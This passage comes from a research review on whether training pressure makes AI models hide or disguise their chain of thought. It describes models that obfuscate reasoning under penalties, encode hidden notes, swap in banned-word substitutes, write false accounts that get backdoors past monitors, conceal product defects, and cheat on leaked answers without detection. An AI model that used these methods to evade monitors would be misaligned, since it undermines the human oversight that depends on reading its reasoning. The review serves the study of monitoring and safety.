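where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more probable. The penalty reaches the reasoning directly through P · ∇ ln π(z). Removing that term blocks the second route, and the researchers call this reward targeting. The first route remains because the other half of the update changes weights that also produce the reasoning. To block it, they had one model write the reasoning and another the answer, a method they call mind and face.

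Researchers tested penalties and remedies in three environments and averaged ten runs of each. In one, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle using a computer terminal, but the correct answer had been changed at random, so the only reliable way to find it was to read the file that checked submissions. One penalty applied when the output named the file, and another when a language model judged that the output discussed reading it. Under both penalties, the model nearly always submitted the correct answer, but its reasoning mentioned the file less often. Combining the two remedies restored these mentions with little loss of reward.

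In another environment, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had also randomized, with a hint that revealed the answer. Penalizing mentions of the hint in the output made the model mention it much less in its reasoning, although the model kept using the hint. Here, each remedy alone preserved the mentions but reduced the reward, and the two together brought the reward close to zero.

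In the last environment in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. Outputs were penalized if they contained the fully expanded derivative, which then disappeared from the reasoning too. A reader objected that writing the expanded derivative was the behaviour the penalty targeted, so its disappearance meant the penalty had worked. The researchers agreed that this was not obfuscation, but they regard it as a large change in the kind of reasoning the model did. The result still shows that a penalty on the output can reshape the reasoning.

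The terminal and hint tasks are artificial because the model could succeed only by doing the thing it was not supposed to mention. Training could make the model mention it less, but there was no honest solution to reward. In Baker and colleagues' tasks, an honest solution could earn the full reward, and the penalty made honest solutions more common. The terminal and hint tasks therefore cannot show how much misbehaviour a penalty on outputs would prevent when an honest solution can also earn the full reward.

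The team's earlier research note on spillover drew a related question about how hard the researchers had to work to produce the effect. If they had needed to relax many conditions before it appeared, that would have been good news for monitoring. They replied that the word penalties were the first they had tried, though they had gone through a few sets of instructions for the language-model judge before it worked properly.

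In the note's experiments, runs with the judge's penalty also had an average pass rate 11 percentage points below runs without it. Hiding may have been hard enough to interfere with the task. But those runs lasted only 10,000 episodes, and one run of 40,000 episodes reached a pass rate of 87 percent, above the shorter runs' average of 82.6 percent, while the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05. This result gives no sign that the lower pass rate is permanent, but one run is not enough to show whether the gap disappears with more training.

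The researchers found that the model obfuscated its reasoning by leaving out intermediate steps or by naming one method when it had clearly used another. They say this is compatible with earlier findings that models keep writing down reasoning they need for the task. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes the earlier evidence on reinforcement learning and monitorability as inconsistent. Tasks differ in how much they depend on written reasoning, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

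### Pressure without a penalty on content

Some training rewards or penalizes reasoning without regard to its contents. For example, developers sometimes reward short reasoning because it costs less to run. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B this way for 200 steps on science questions, giving the bonus for brevity only when the answer was correct. On a related test, the average length of its reasoning fell from 71 sentences to 24.

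That is a large edit by word count, but the reasoning lost much less of its value to a monitor. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it was understandable and contained everything needed to reach the output. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 42 to 37 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Penalizing length mostly removed text the reader didn't need, whereas Baker and colleagues' penalty removed the sentences that mattered most to a monitor.

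A model can also learn to hide its reasoning by reading about monitors. Anwar and colleagues reproduced a customer-support model devised by Haskins and colleagues, a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to conceal product defects by training on invented documents. The documents then described a monitor that reads chains of thought and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected plans to conceal defects. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the reasoning.

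After this training, the model denied a defect in 55.6 percent of the conversations about defective products, compared with 0.7 percent for the original model. The monitor caught 39.5 percent of the denials. The average chain of thought had grown from 88 tokens to 124, so the model had not just stopped writing out its reasoning. Further training for informative reasoning cut denials to 24.5 percent and raised the share the monitor caught to 93.1 percent, a fuller recovery than in the coding experiment. This may be because the documents applied less pressure than direct training against a monitor, but the two experiments used different models and tasks.

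### Does hiding spread to new tasks?

Obfuscation might be a local edit, in which a model learns to leave out one telltale sentence on one task but remains open everywhere else. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues' simulation of a two-peaked policy suggested that reinforcement learning can alter one kind of behaviour and leave others largely intact.

Experiments by Hadida and colleagues (2026), which Anwar and colleagues cite as evidence of obfuscation on unseen tasks, suggest the opposite. Hadida's team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice tasks in which the prompt leaked information and told the model to ignore it, but the reward favoured using it. In one task, the leak was a set of incorrect grader's scores. In others, it was the user's mistaken belief, a narrow set of tests that a faulty program would pass, or a benefit to the user from choosing a morally corrupt option.

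Each run used three of the four tasks for training and the fourth for testing. The researchers held out each task in turn and repeated the procedure with four random seeds. They mixed in 800 ordinary questions to keep the models' general behaviour stable. A language model penalized any admission of using the leak, either in the chain of thought or, in separate runs, only in the summary shown to the user.

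When the chain of thought was penalized, the models exploited the leaks in the training tasks at close to the maximum rate, while a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. They also exploited the leak in the task they had not trained on, and detection again stayed near zero. The same happened on medical questions in which a user expressed a dangerous false belief. Penalizing only the summary also produced hidden cheating on unfamiliar tasks. In one example, the model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns, then chose the user's preferred remedy, essential oils, over the correct treatment.

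The published curves show the clearest of the four runs, so they show that the spread can happen, but not how often. A further test suggests the spread has limits. The leaks had appeared between special markers in training, so the models might have learned a rule about the markers instead of a habit of concealing cheats. When the researchers moved the leaks into ordinary prose, Qwen3-8B still hid its cheating on the held-out task in two of the four rotations. It did not hide its cheating in the rotation that left out mistaken beliefs, and the result was unclear in the one that left out morally corrupt choices.

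The text may have changed little on any single task, since some of the concealing reasoning looked like normal engagement with the question. But the change was broad across tasks, because the models applied what they had learned to prompts where they had never been penalized. Three different tasks shared one penalty, which made this more likely because a general habit of not mentioning leaks earned more reward than a separate trick for each task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied training of this kind favours general strategies. The penalized models were small, though, and could exploit the leaks without much reasoning.

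### When developers exposed the reasoning by accident

Several companies say they try not to reward or penalize their models' reasoning, but some have done it anyway. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes involved operating graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

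Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two further incidents. An earlier error exposed the reasoning to oversight in less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

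Some of the code that could see the reasoning may have ignored it, so exposure did not necessarily lead to a penalty. In some cases, though, that code included preference models, a kind of reward model. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

The company's test results are mixed. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not reduce its performance in mathematics, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but this test cannot show what the model leaves out. In SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0 percent for previous models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. On another test of secret side tasks,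 Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below Claude Opus, depending on the setting, and it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the error. Opus 4.6 had the same exposure, so it cannot serve as a control, and Mythos Preview was also generally more capable. A clean test would require training the model twice, once with the exposure and once without, which would be very expensive.

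OpenAI investigated the effects of grading a model's reasoning after finding that graders for some of its recent models had seen it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the runs. OpenAI compared the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear difference. The model's monitorability score stayed roughly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in its monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

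In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought to see how much it took to change them. All but one exposed more samples to the pressure than the training of any released model had. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties the researchers tracked.

Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence is good for arguing against a large, general loss of monitorability, but less useful for detecting the disappearance of something rare. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected runs, and the grader penalizes it only in those runs. The penalty would then apply to about 15 runs per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). Training might still remove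 the statement without changing the overall score.

This would be hard to detect in an evaluation. If the statement appeared in 0.1 percent of ordinary runs, a test of 2,000 runs would contain two on average, and about 14 percent of such tests would contain none even if nothing had changed. The comparison between graders has a similar weakness. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, so if access to the reasoning added one percentage point, the increase could go unnoticed. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that OpenAI's error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs.

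Developers can check more directly whether the reward depends on the reasoning, even if no one intended it to. Redwood Research suggests taking a sample of finished runs, changing only the reasoning, and seeing whether the reward changes. OpenAI found its own error with an automatic system for detecting this dependence, which it also used to scan past runs.

Accidental grading may not be the most important source of pressure. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the known errors are not the main reason. Claude models sometimes think in the output that users see, so ordinary training of that output may carry over to the chain of thought. This would be the same spillover through shared weights that occurred in the small-scale experiments, but nobody has measured its size in these models.

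Pressure on one model can also affect its successors. Anthropic begins training new models on transcripts from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. So even if a developer stopped exposing reasoning to the reward, a new model could still learn from older transcripts what to leave out.

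## Do models swap a few words or hide their reasoning altogether?

The coding agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment could disable a test without first writing that it planned to, so when a monitor penalized the plan, the agent left it out. If a model has to write something down to reach the right answer, it can't leave it out and needs another way to write it, such as a near synonym, a private code, or a text that appears to be about something else.

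### Banning the words a model needs

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to multiply pairs of numbers such as 234 and 789. The model has to break such a problem into smaller multiplications in its chain of thought. The monitor was a list of forbidden strings, all ways of writing multiplication, and each one that appeared in the reasoning lowered the reward. The researchers also heavily penalized very short responses, so the model could not avoid the forbidden strings by writing nothing.

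At first the list banned one string, and the model switched to another common way of writing the same operation. The researchers extended the list to seven strings, and the model switched to a different multiplication sign. They then banned about seventy synonyms suggested by a language model, and the trained model used an unlisted character that looked almost identical to the original. Each time, it kept the same method of solving the problem. Getting around the longest list took about 110 minutes of training, compared with about 60 for the shortest, although the longest list had about seventy times as many strings.

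Swapping one word for another is about the smallest change possible in edit distance, and a reader would still follow the reasoning easily. But it can be a large change in KL divergence if the base model rarely used the substitute.

The shape of the penalty encouraged models to replace a banned string everywhere it appeared. With the researchers' settings, the penalty for the first banned string was 0.98 points for 20 occurrences, 0.86 for 10 and 0.18 for one. Replacing 10 of 20 occurrences would therefore gain a model only 0.12 points, while replacing the other 10 would gain another 0.86.

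### Substitutes with no related meaning

In another task, Skaf and colleagues told the model which side of a coin was up and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before. The model had to name the final side, and the monitor penalized the usual words for the two sides. These words have no obvious synonyms, and in the runs that succeeded, the model replaced them with arbitrary symbols that differed from run to run.

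To check that the symbols carried the reasoning, the researchers wrote the first entry of the model's chain of thought themselves, using the same symbol for every problem. Accuracy fell from 98 percent to 55 or 56 percent, depending on the symbol. When they wrote the start of that entry without a symbol, accuracy stayed at 98 percent. Any one symbol is correct for about half the problems, so a model that relied entirely on the written symbol should also be right about half the time.

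Even after extensive tuning to encourage exploration, the model discovered such a code by itself in only one of the three final runs. Training went faster when the prompt suggested a code or when the researchers added coded solutions to the training batches. As with rare cheats, training can reinforce a substitute only once the model happens to write it, so near equivalents that the base model already uses have a large advantage.

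### Names the monitor never penalized

Skaf and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed. The monitor penalized certain characters' names in the reasoning. When tested on stories with names that had never appeared in training, the model avoided many of those names too. It used nicknames, initials and generic nouns instead, and sometimes switched to Chinese. These substitutions appeared on the test stories almost as soon as the penalties began, so the model had learned a general habit of disguising names, not just a list of replacements.

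Whether the model relied on the disguised names to reason is less clear. It could already do the task reasonably well before training, and the researchers ran the fixed-symbol check only on the coin task. Scores did drop when the model almost stopped using names and recovered as it began to disguise them, which suggests that the disguises helped. But in some of the published samples the model seems to mix up the people, and in one it treats a name in the question as a typo.

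Two early mistakes in this experiment show how much the kind of change depends on the set-up. One version of the prompt told the model how to format its final answer, and the model began applying that format to names, which happened to evade the monitor. In another version, the reward added the task score to the score for avoiding names. The task counted for too little, so the model wrote random tokens that contained no names and made no attempt at the task. The researchers then switched to a formula in which a high score on one part could not make up for a very low score on the other. The model now also had to answer correctly, and it evaded the monitor with small substitutions.

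### Hiding a fact, writing in code and thinking in disguise

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if the monitor cannot detect it and the particular words help the model solve the task. That definition depends on the monitor, so swapping one multiplication sign for another qualifies when the monitor only checks for a list of strings, even though any person could read the result.

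Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three abilities:

- Steganographic messaging is hiding a piece of information that the model already has inside ordinary text.
- Encoded reasoning is working through a problem in a form that readers can't follow, with no attempt to make it look innocent.
- Steganographic reasoning is working through one problem in text that appears to be about another.

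They class the behaviour that Skaf and colleagues found as encoded reasoning.

A monitor can respond to encoded reasoning by flagging any text it cannot read. It may miss a hidden message, but a message only passes on what the model has already worked out. Steganographic reasoning would be much more serious, because a model could use it to think through a long plan in text that the monitor reads but does not find suspicious. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody had previously demonstrated it, apart from one result in which models tracked a two-way choice through a few steps. Their replication suggested that this result was probably not steganographic reasoning.

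### How hard each ability is to learn

Schulz and colleagues asked models to answer an ordinary question while recording the steps of an unrelated calculation in the answer. In the messaging test, they gave the model the values to hide, so it had nothing to calculate. In the encoded reasoning test, they left out the ordinary question. A language model rated how suspicious each answer looked, and the researchers measured how many of the intermediate values they could recover from each answer.

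They first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with reinforcement learning on a calculation with five steps, each with two possible results. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. On steganographic reasoning, it was stuck at 69 percent accuracy after 760 training steps, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It recorded the first value correctly and was close to chance from the third onwards. Getting two values right and guessing the other three would average 70 percent, so the result is roughly what we would expect if the model computed the first couple of steps internally and could not use its own hidden notes to continue. The messaging runs faced the same penalty for suspicious text, so the penalty doesn't explain the gap between messaging and steganographic reasoning.

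Reinforcement learning can fail because the model never happens to produce the right behaviour. To remove that obstacle, the researchers also fine-tuned models on correct worked examples. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95 percent accuracy on two calculations, a running total and a shell game in which the model had to track a ball under one of five cups.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
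|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not learned in 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned in 21,000 | 1,900 | Not learned in 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned in 2,000 | – | – |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. When a model learned steganographic reasoning, it needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for messaging. Inkling's failure and Qwen's on the shell game are weaker evidence than the other failures, because the researchers stopped those runs after only twice as many steps as messaging had taken.

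Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from having to read the last hidden value, work out the next one, disguise it and continue a sensible answer to the visible question, all each time the model writes a word. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the one visible task on which steganographic reasoning came easily, a packing puzzle in which the model tries out several combinations of items. Because it doesn't matter much which combinations it tries, the model can use these choices to record hidden values without making the answer worse.

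On the packing puzzle, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100 percent accuracy within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage the hidden calculation from instructions and examples alone. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer without writing any steps. In a further run, the researchers described the hiding method but rewarded only the final answer to the hidden calculation. The small Qwen model stayed at chance, while one with 397 billion parameters started using the method and reached 100 percent by step 30. Outcome rewards can therefore be enough to teach a capable model to use hidden notes, at least if it can already write them.

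The researchers changed one value in the hidden notes partway through to test whether the successful models relied on them. After the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others lost track completely. This is good evidence that the models were reading their notes, although training included nothing like these altered notes, and a model might behave differently when its notes are intact.

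These results measure whether models can learn the skill when someone sets out to teach it, so they probably overstate how readily it would appear by accident. But Schulz and colleagues tested the strongest models only with instructions and examples, the weakest of their three methods. In both comparisons on the packing puzzle, only the more capable model succeeded. Someone might also find a way of hiding reasoning that works in any text and is as easy as the packing puzzle. Ordinary coding work already involves many arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable.

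### Talking a monitor round

Anthropic tested a more realistic kind of hidden reasoning in *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025). Its researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming contest problems while inserting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a particular input triggers. They trained one version of the model to evade a monitor that read only the final code, a second to evade a monitor that also read the reasoning, and a third to evade both monitors together. They set the monitors' thresholds so that each setup wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest solutions.

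The researchers then varied the limit on the model's reasoning, from 512 tokens upwards, and counted how often a correct solution contained a working backdoor that went undetected. If the model could reason about the backdoor without triggering the monitor, more reasoning should have raised this rate.

Reasoning did help the version trained against the code monitor, which discussed its backdoors at length in reasoning that this monitor never saw. The version trained against the reasoning monitor also improved, mostly with the first small amount of reasoning. It had learned to describe suspicious code as a harmless way of handling unusual inputs, which got its backdoors past the reasoning monitor. But the backdoors were still blatant, and the code monitor caught them. The version trained against both monitors did not benefit from reasoning.

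The persuasive version reasoned in ordinary text about the code it was going to write but gave a false account of what the code was for. It did not swap words or use encoded language. The false account changes the text's likelihood only slightly, but it greatly changes what a trusting reader would conclude. Models trained on human feedback in Wen and colleagues' study similarly learned to argue for wrong answers.

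Anthropic gave the model considerable help. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on reasoning that another copy of it had rewritten to sound less suspicious, and it tested the model against the same monitors used in training. But the experiments used several orders of magnitude less computation than training a released model does, and Anthropic says they should not be taken as an argument for training against reasoning monitors at full scale.

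Readers raised other doubts in the LessWrong discussion of the post. One objected that the researchers had removed comments from the code before the code monitor read it, so the model couldn't use them to persuade that monitor too. One of the people involved replied that comments allow easy tricks that probably need no reasoning to devise. Another reader pointed out that the monitor had been shown much of the model's instructions, which indicated what to look for, and that a backdoor is easier to verify than, say, deliberately poor work. Both would make hiding reasoning seem harder than it is.

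Other work that Anthropic cites suggests that models perform worse when they disguise their reasoning. When Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models to reason in a cipher, the models' success rate on honest tasks fell from 66.6 to 37.6 percent. The evaluation group METR studied models that used a clue without admitting it, and found that a detector could still identify 99.3 percent of the cases from the reasoning. Leaving out the admission is a small edit, and the steps that show the model used the clue often remain for a monitor to find.

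### A forbidden fact in the tone of a summary

A model has a much easier job when it only needs to pass on one fact. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalized any direct or indirect mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

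After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 out of 1. To confirm that nationality was the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision labeled correct, and the model's performance fell sharply.

The rewritten summaries differed in how they presented the facts. For a Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, the summary noted that the loan was small compared with her income. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little income she had left after expenses. Both statements were true. In *Optimization around Control*, his talk about the work, Farquhar says that even a person would find the difference hard to spot without seeing the two summaries side by side.

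In Schulz and colleagues' terms this is messaging, and the message is a single bit, accept or reject. The edit distance between the two summaries is moderate, and both are likely text. The link between text and action also partly remains, because a reader who noticed the gloomy tone could predict the rejection but couldn't see that nationality set the tone.

The method became more specialized as training went on. Farquhar and colleagues tested the summaries with a separate decision-maker that had not been trained with the summarizer. Early in training, the trick was a small change that needed little coordination between the two steps, presumably because any reader would be less inclined to approve a loan after reading a gloomy summary. Later the model found a more effective trick that did depend on coordination and was closer to a private signal.

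In one experiment, the researchers accidentally gave the monitor's reward the wrong sign, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through framing, which suggests that the monitor hadn't taught it to hide nationality. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that reinforcement learning built on that habit. The pressure to pass the information on came from the reward for correct decisions. When the researchers kept the same monitor but stopped that reward from influencing how the model wrote the summary, the decisions no longer depended on nationality.

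### Strange text that no monitor caused

Reasoning can also change a great deal when nobody penalizes what it contains. How large the change looks depends on how researchers measure legibility. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives reasoning 0 out of 4 for legibility if it is in a different language from the prompt, but it scores completeness separately, so the same reasoning could still get 4 out of 4 for completeness. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue for judging reasoning by how well weaker models can use it, since developers often rely on weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

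In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a part of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. During this period, the model reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or watching it. It also made more use of words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which had been rare early on, and a growing share of these uses referred to oversight outside the task it had been given. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this because the words are ordinary. A monitor that searched for "grader" would have missed passages that used these words instead, even though training had not penalized the word "grader".

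Other models mix languages. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the GPT-5.3-Codex system card as reporting that 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. Although the increase is 34-fold, these words are still a small share of the text, and a monitor that reads both languages would miss little of the reasoning.

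DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example of training on outcomes, because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and fine-tuned the later model R1 on readable examples to fix this. People in the same discussion disagree about how hard R1-Zero's reasoning was to read, and one recalls it as much clearer than o3's.

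Some gibberish has causes other than the reward or the monitor. A widely cited experiment found that R1's reasoning was often illegible. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran it with the same 100 science questions and GPT-4o grading, but used a different company to host the model.

| | Original host | Different host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
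| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions with the least legible reasoning, the model was wrong 78 percent of the time when run by the original host and 48 percent of the time when run by the new one. The original host had probably set the model up badly. The original experiment's author accepted this criticism, but added that illegible reasoning might still be useful to a model even if readable reasoning would work better. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and describes limits to using language models to judge legibility.

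### When is a monitor to blame?

Reasoning can become strange without a monitor, so strange text after training against one is only weak evidence that the monitor was responsible. Suppose that reasoning turns strange in 40 percent of runs with a monitor's penalty and 30 percent without one. If a model was equally likely to have been trained with or without the penalty, seeing strange reasoning raises the chance that it was trained with the penalty from 50 to only 57 percent.

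Pressure on reasoning can still make it stranger. The final version of o3 sometimes repeated the same few words over and over. A commenter who had worked on the OpenAI study attributed most of this to the later safety training, which included fine-tuning directly on the chain of thought. On that account, the earlier capability training had already changed what o3's words meant.

The same commenter argued that developers should be suspicious when a model's reasoning suddenly becomes tidy English, because someone may have applied pressure to it. An opponent replied that many companies' models reason in fairly plain English, including some more capable than o3, and that the strangeness of o3's reasoning may simply come from an untidy training process. He also objected that a theory that blames hidden pressure for every readable chain of thought cannot be tested from outside. Public information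 cannot settle the dispute, because most companies do not reveal how they treat their models' reasoning.

Training on an older model's transcripts complicates this further, because the new model may pick up both odd vocabulary and what Redwood Research calls obfuscated thinking. A run with no monitor could then show the effects of a monitor used on an earlier model. The clean test is again to train the same starting model with and without the penalty, then run both copies on the same software. Farquhar and colleagues came close to this when they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, and the result changed their explanation for the hiding.

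## Are newer models better able to change what they write without changing what they do?

Most of the models that Schulz and colleagues tested struggled to disguise a long calculation inside innocent text, but a model that can do the calculation internally doesn't have to write it down at all. Whether a small edit will get past a monitor that reads the model's reasoning therefore depends on how much the model needs to write.

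Suppose a monitor flags any reasoning that contains a plan to cheat. In 1,000 attempts at a hard task, an agent solves the problem honestly 20 times and tries to cheat without writing a plan 50 times. In the other 930 attempts, it either writes a plan to cheat, which the monitor flags, or fails. Of the 50 attempts to cheat without writing a plan, 2 percent work if the agent needs a written plan, compared with 90 percent if it can work out the cheat internally. The table shows what remains when a developer keeps only the passing attempts that the monitor doesn't flag.

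| | Agent needs the written plan | Agent doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 20 | 20 |
| Cheats that pass without a written plan | 1 | 45 |
| Cheating among unflagged passes | 5% | 69% |
| Least KL from the base model | 3.9 nats | 2.7 nats |

The agent that can cheat without writing out a plan doesn't have to change as much, and it shifts toward cheating. The agent that needs the plan nearly always fails when it leaves the plan out, so most of its work that gets past the monitor is honest. To keep cheating at its old rate, it would have to disguise the plan, which is usually a larger change than leaving it out.

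Researchers track two abilities as proxies for whether a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. No-CoT capability is how hard a task the model can do without writing any reasoning. In the example, it determines whether a cheat the agent doesn't write out works 2 percent or 90 percent of the time. CoT controllability is how well the model can follow instructions about its reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. It affects how often the agent could leave the plan out of its reasoning if it had a reason to.

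### Harder problems with no written working

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues tested how well models perform without a chain of thought, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, puzzles, strategy and other subjects. They measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. They report that this horizon had doubled roughly every year.

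OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then moved well ahead of that trend. With data up to April 2026, the project's median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, although anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible because the model answered nearly all the questions in the suite. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks whose steps must be done in order, such as looking up an item that points to a second, which points to a third. A model would be expected to need written notes for such tasks.

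The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years.

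Much of this increase may come from changes that developers made for reasons unrelated to monitors. Pachocki and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary writing, and developers have always tried to reduce it. A plausible reason for the link is that people often leave out steps when they write, so a model has to work out the missing steps internally to predict the next line of a proof or a program. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence of a strong correlation and argued that every leading developer should publish its own figures.

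Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing each word. Looping weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text, because it increases the number of steps a model can do before it writes anything. A 60-layer model that runs its layers four times can do up to 240 sequential steps per word instead of 60.

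The longer horizon makes little difference to simple cheats such as disabling a test. It matters more for cheats that would take a person ten minutes or half an hour to work out, which an agent might previously have had to plan in writing.

### Control over the reasoning text

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task takes a problem from an existing benchmark of science, general knowledge, tool use or programming and adds an instruction about the reasoning. The instruction might be to avoid certain relevant keywords, write only in lowercase or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

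Across the 13 reasoning models tested, compliance ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. The models generally understood the instruction and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. An automatic search for better prompts raised compliance on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

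Low compliance might only mean that nobody had trained the models for this. METR (2026) fine-tuned models on ReasonIF, another test of whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, and their compliance on CoT-Control rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Leaving out the one type of instruction that the two tests nearly share reduced the gain to 5.0 points. METR cautioned that the tests have a similar structure, so the skill may have generalized less than the gain suggests, and that the effect on agents working over many turns is unclear.

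By September, a new model, Astra, had far exceeded the March range. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that compliance rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra when their reasoning was the same length. Matching the length matters because a model that writes less has fewer chances to fail to comply, and Astra can do more without written reasoning.

Slips also explain why control fails in long reasoning. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, a model that complies 60.9 percent of the time at one length will comply only 14 percent of the time at four times that length, slightly worse than Sol at the original length. AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had great difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The March study likewise found that compliance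 fell as models reasoned for longer.

The two OpenAI studies seem to conflict on the effect of reinforcement learning. In the March study, the compliance of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during training. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The training data may account for the difference. OLMo earned reward only for mathematics, so nothing in training preserved its ability to follow instructions, and if its reasoning grew longer, it had more chances to violate them. A commercial model usually also earns reward for doing what users ask, and that habit could carry over to instructions about its reasoning.

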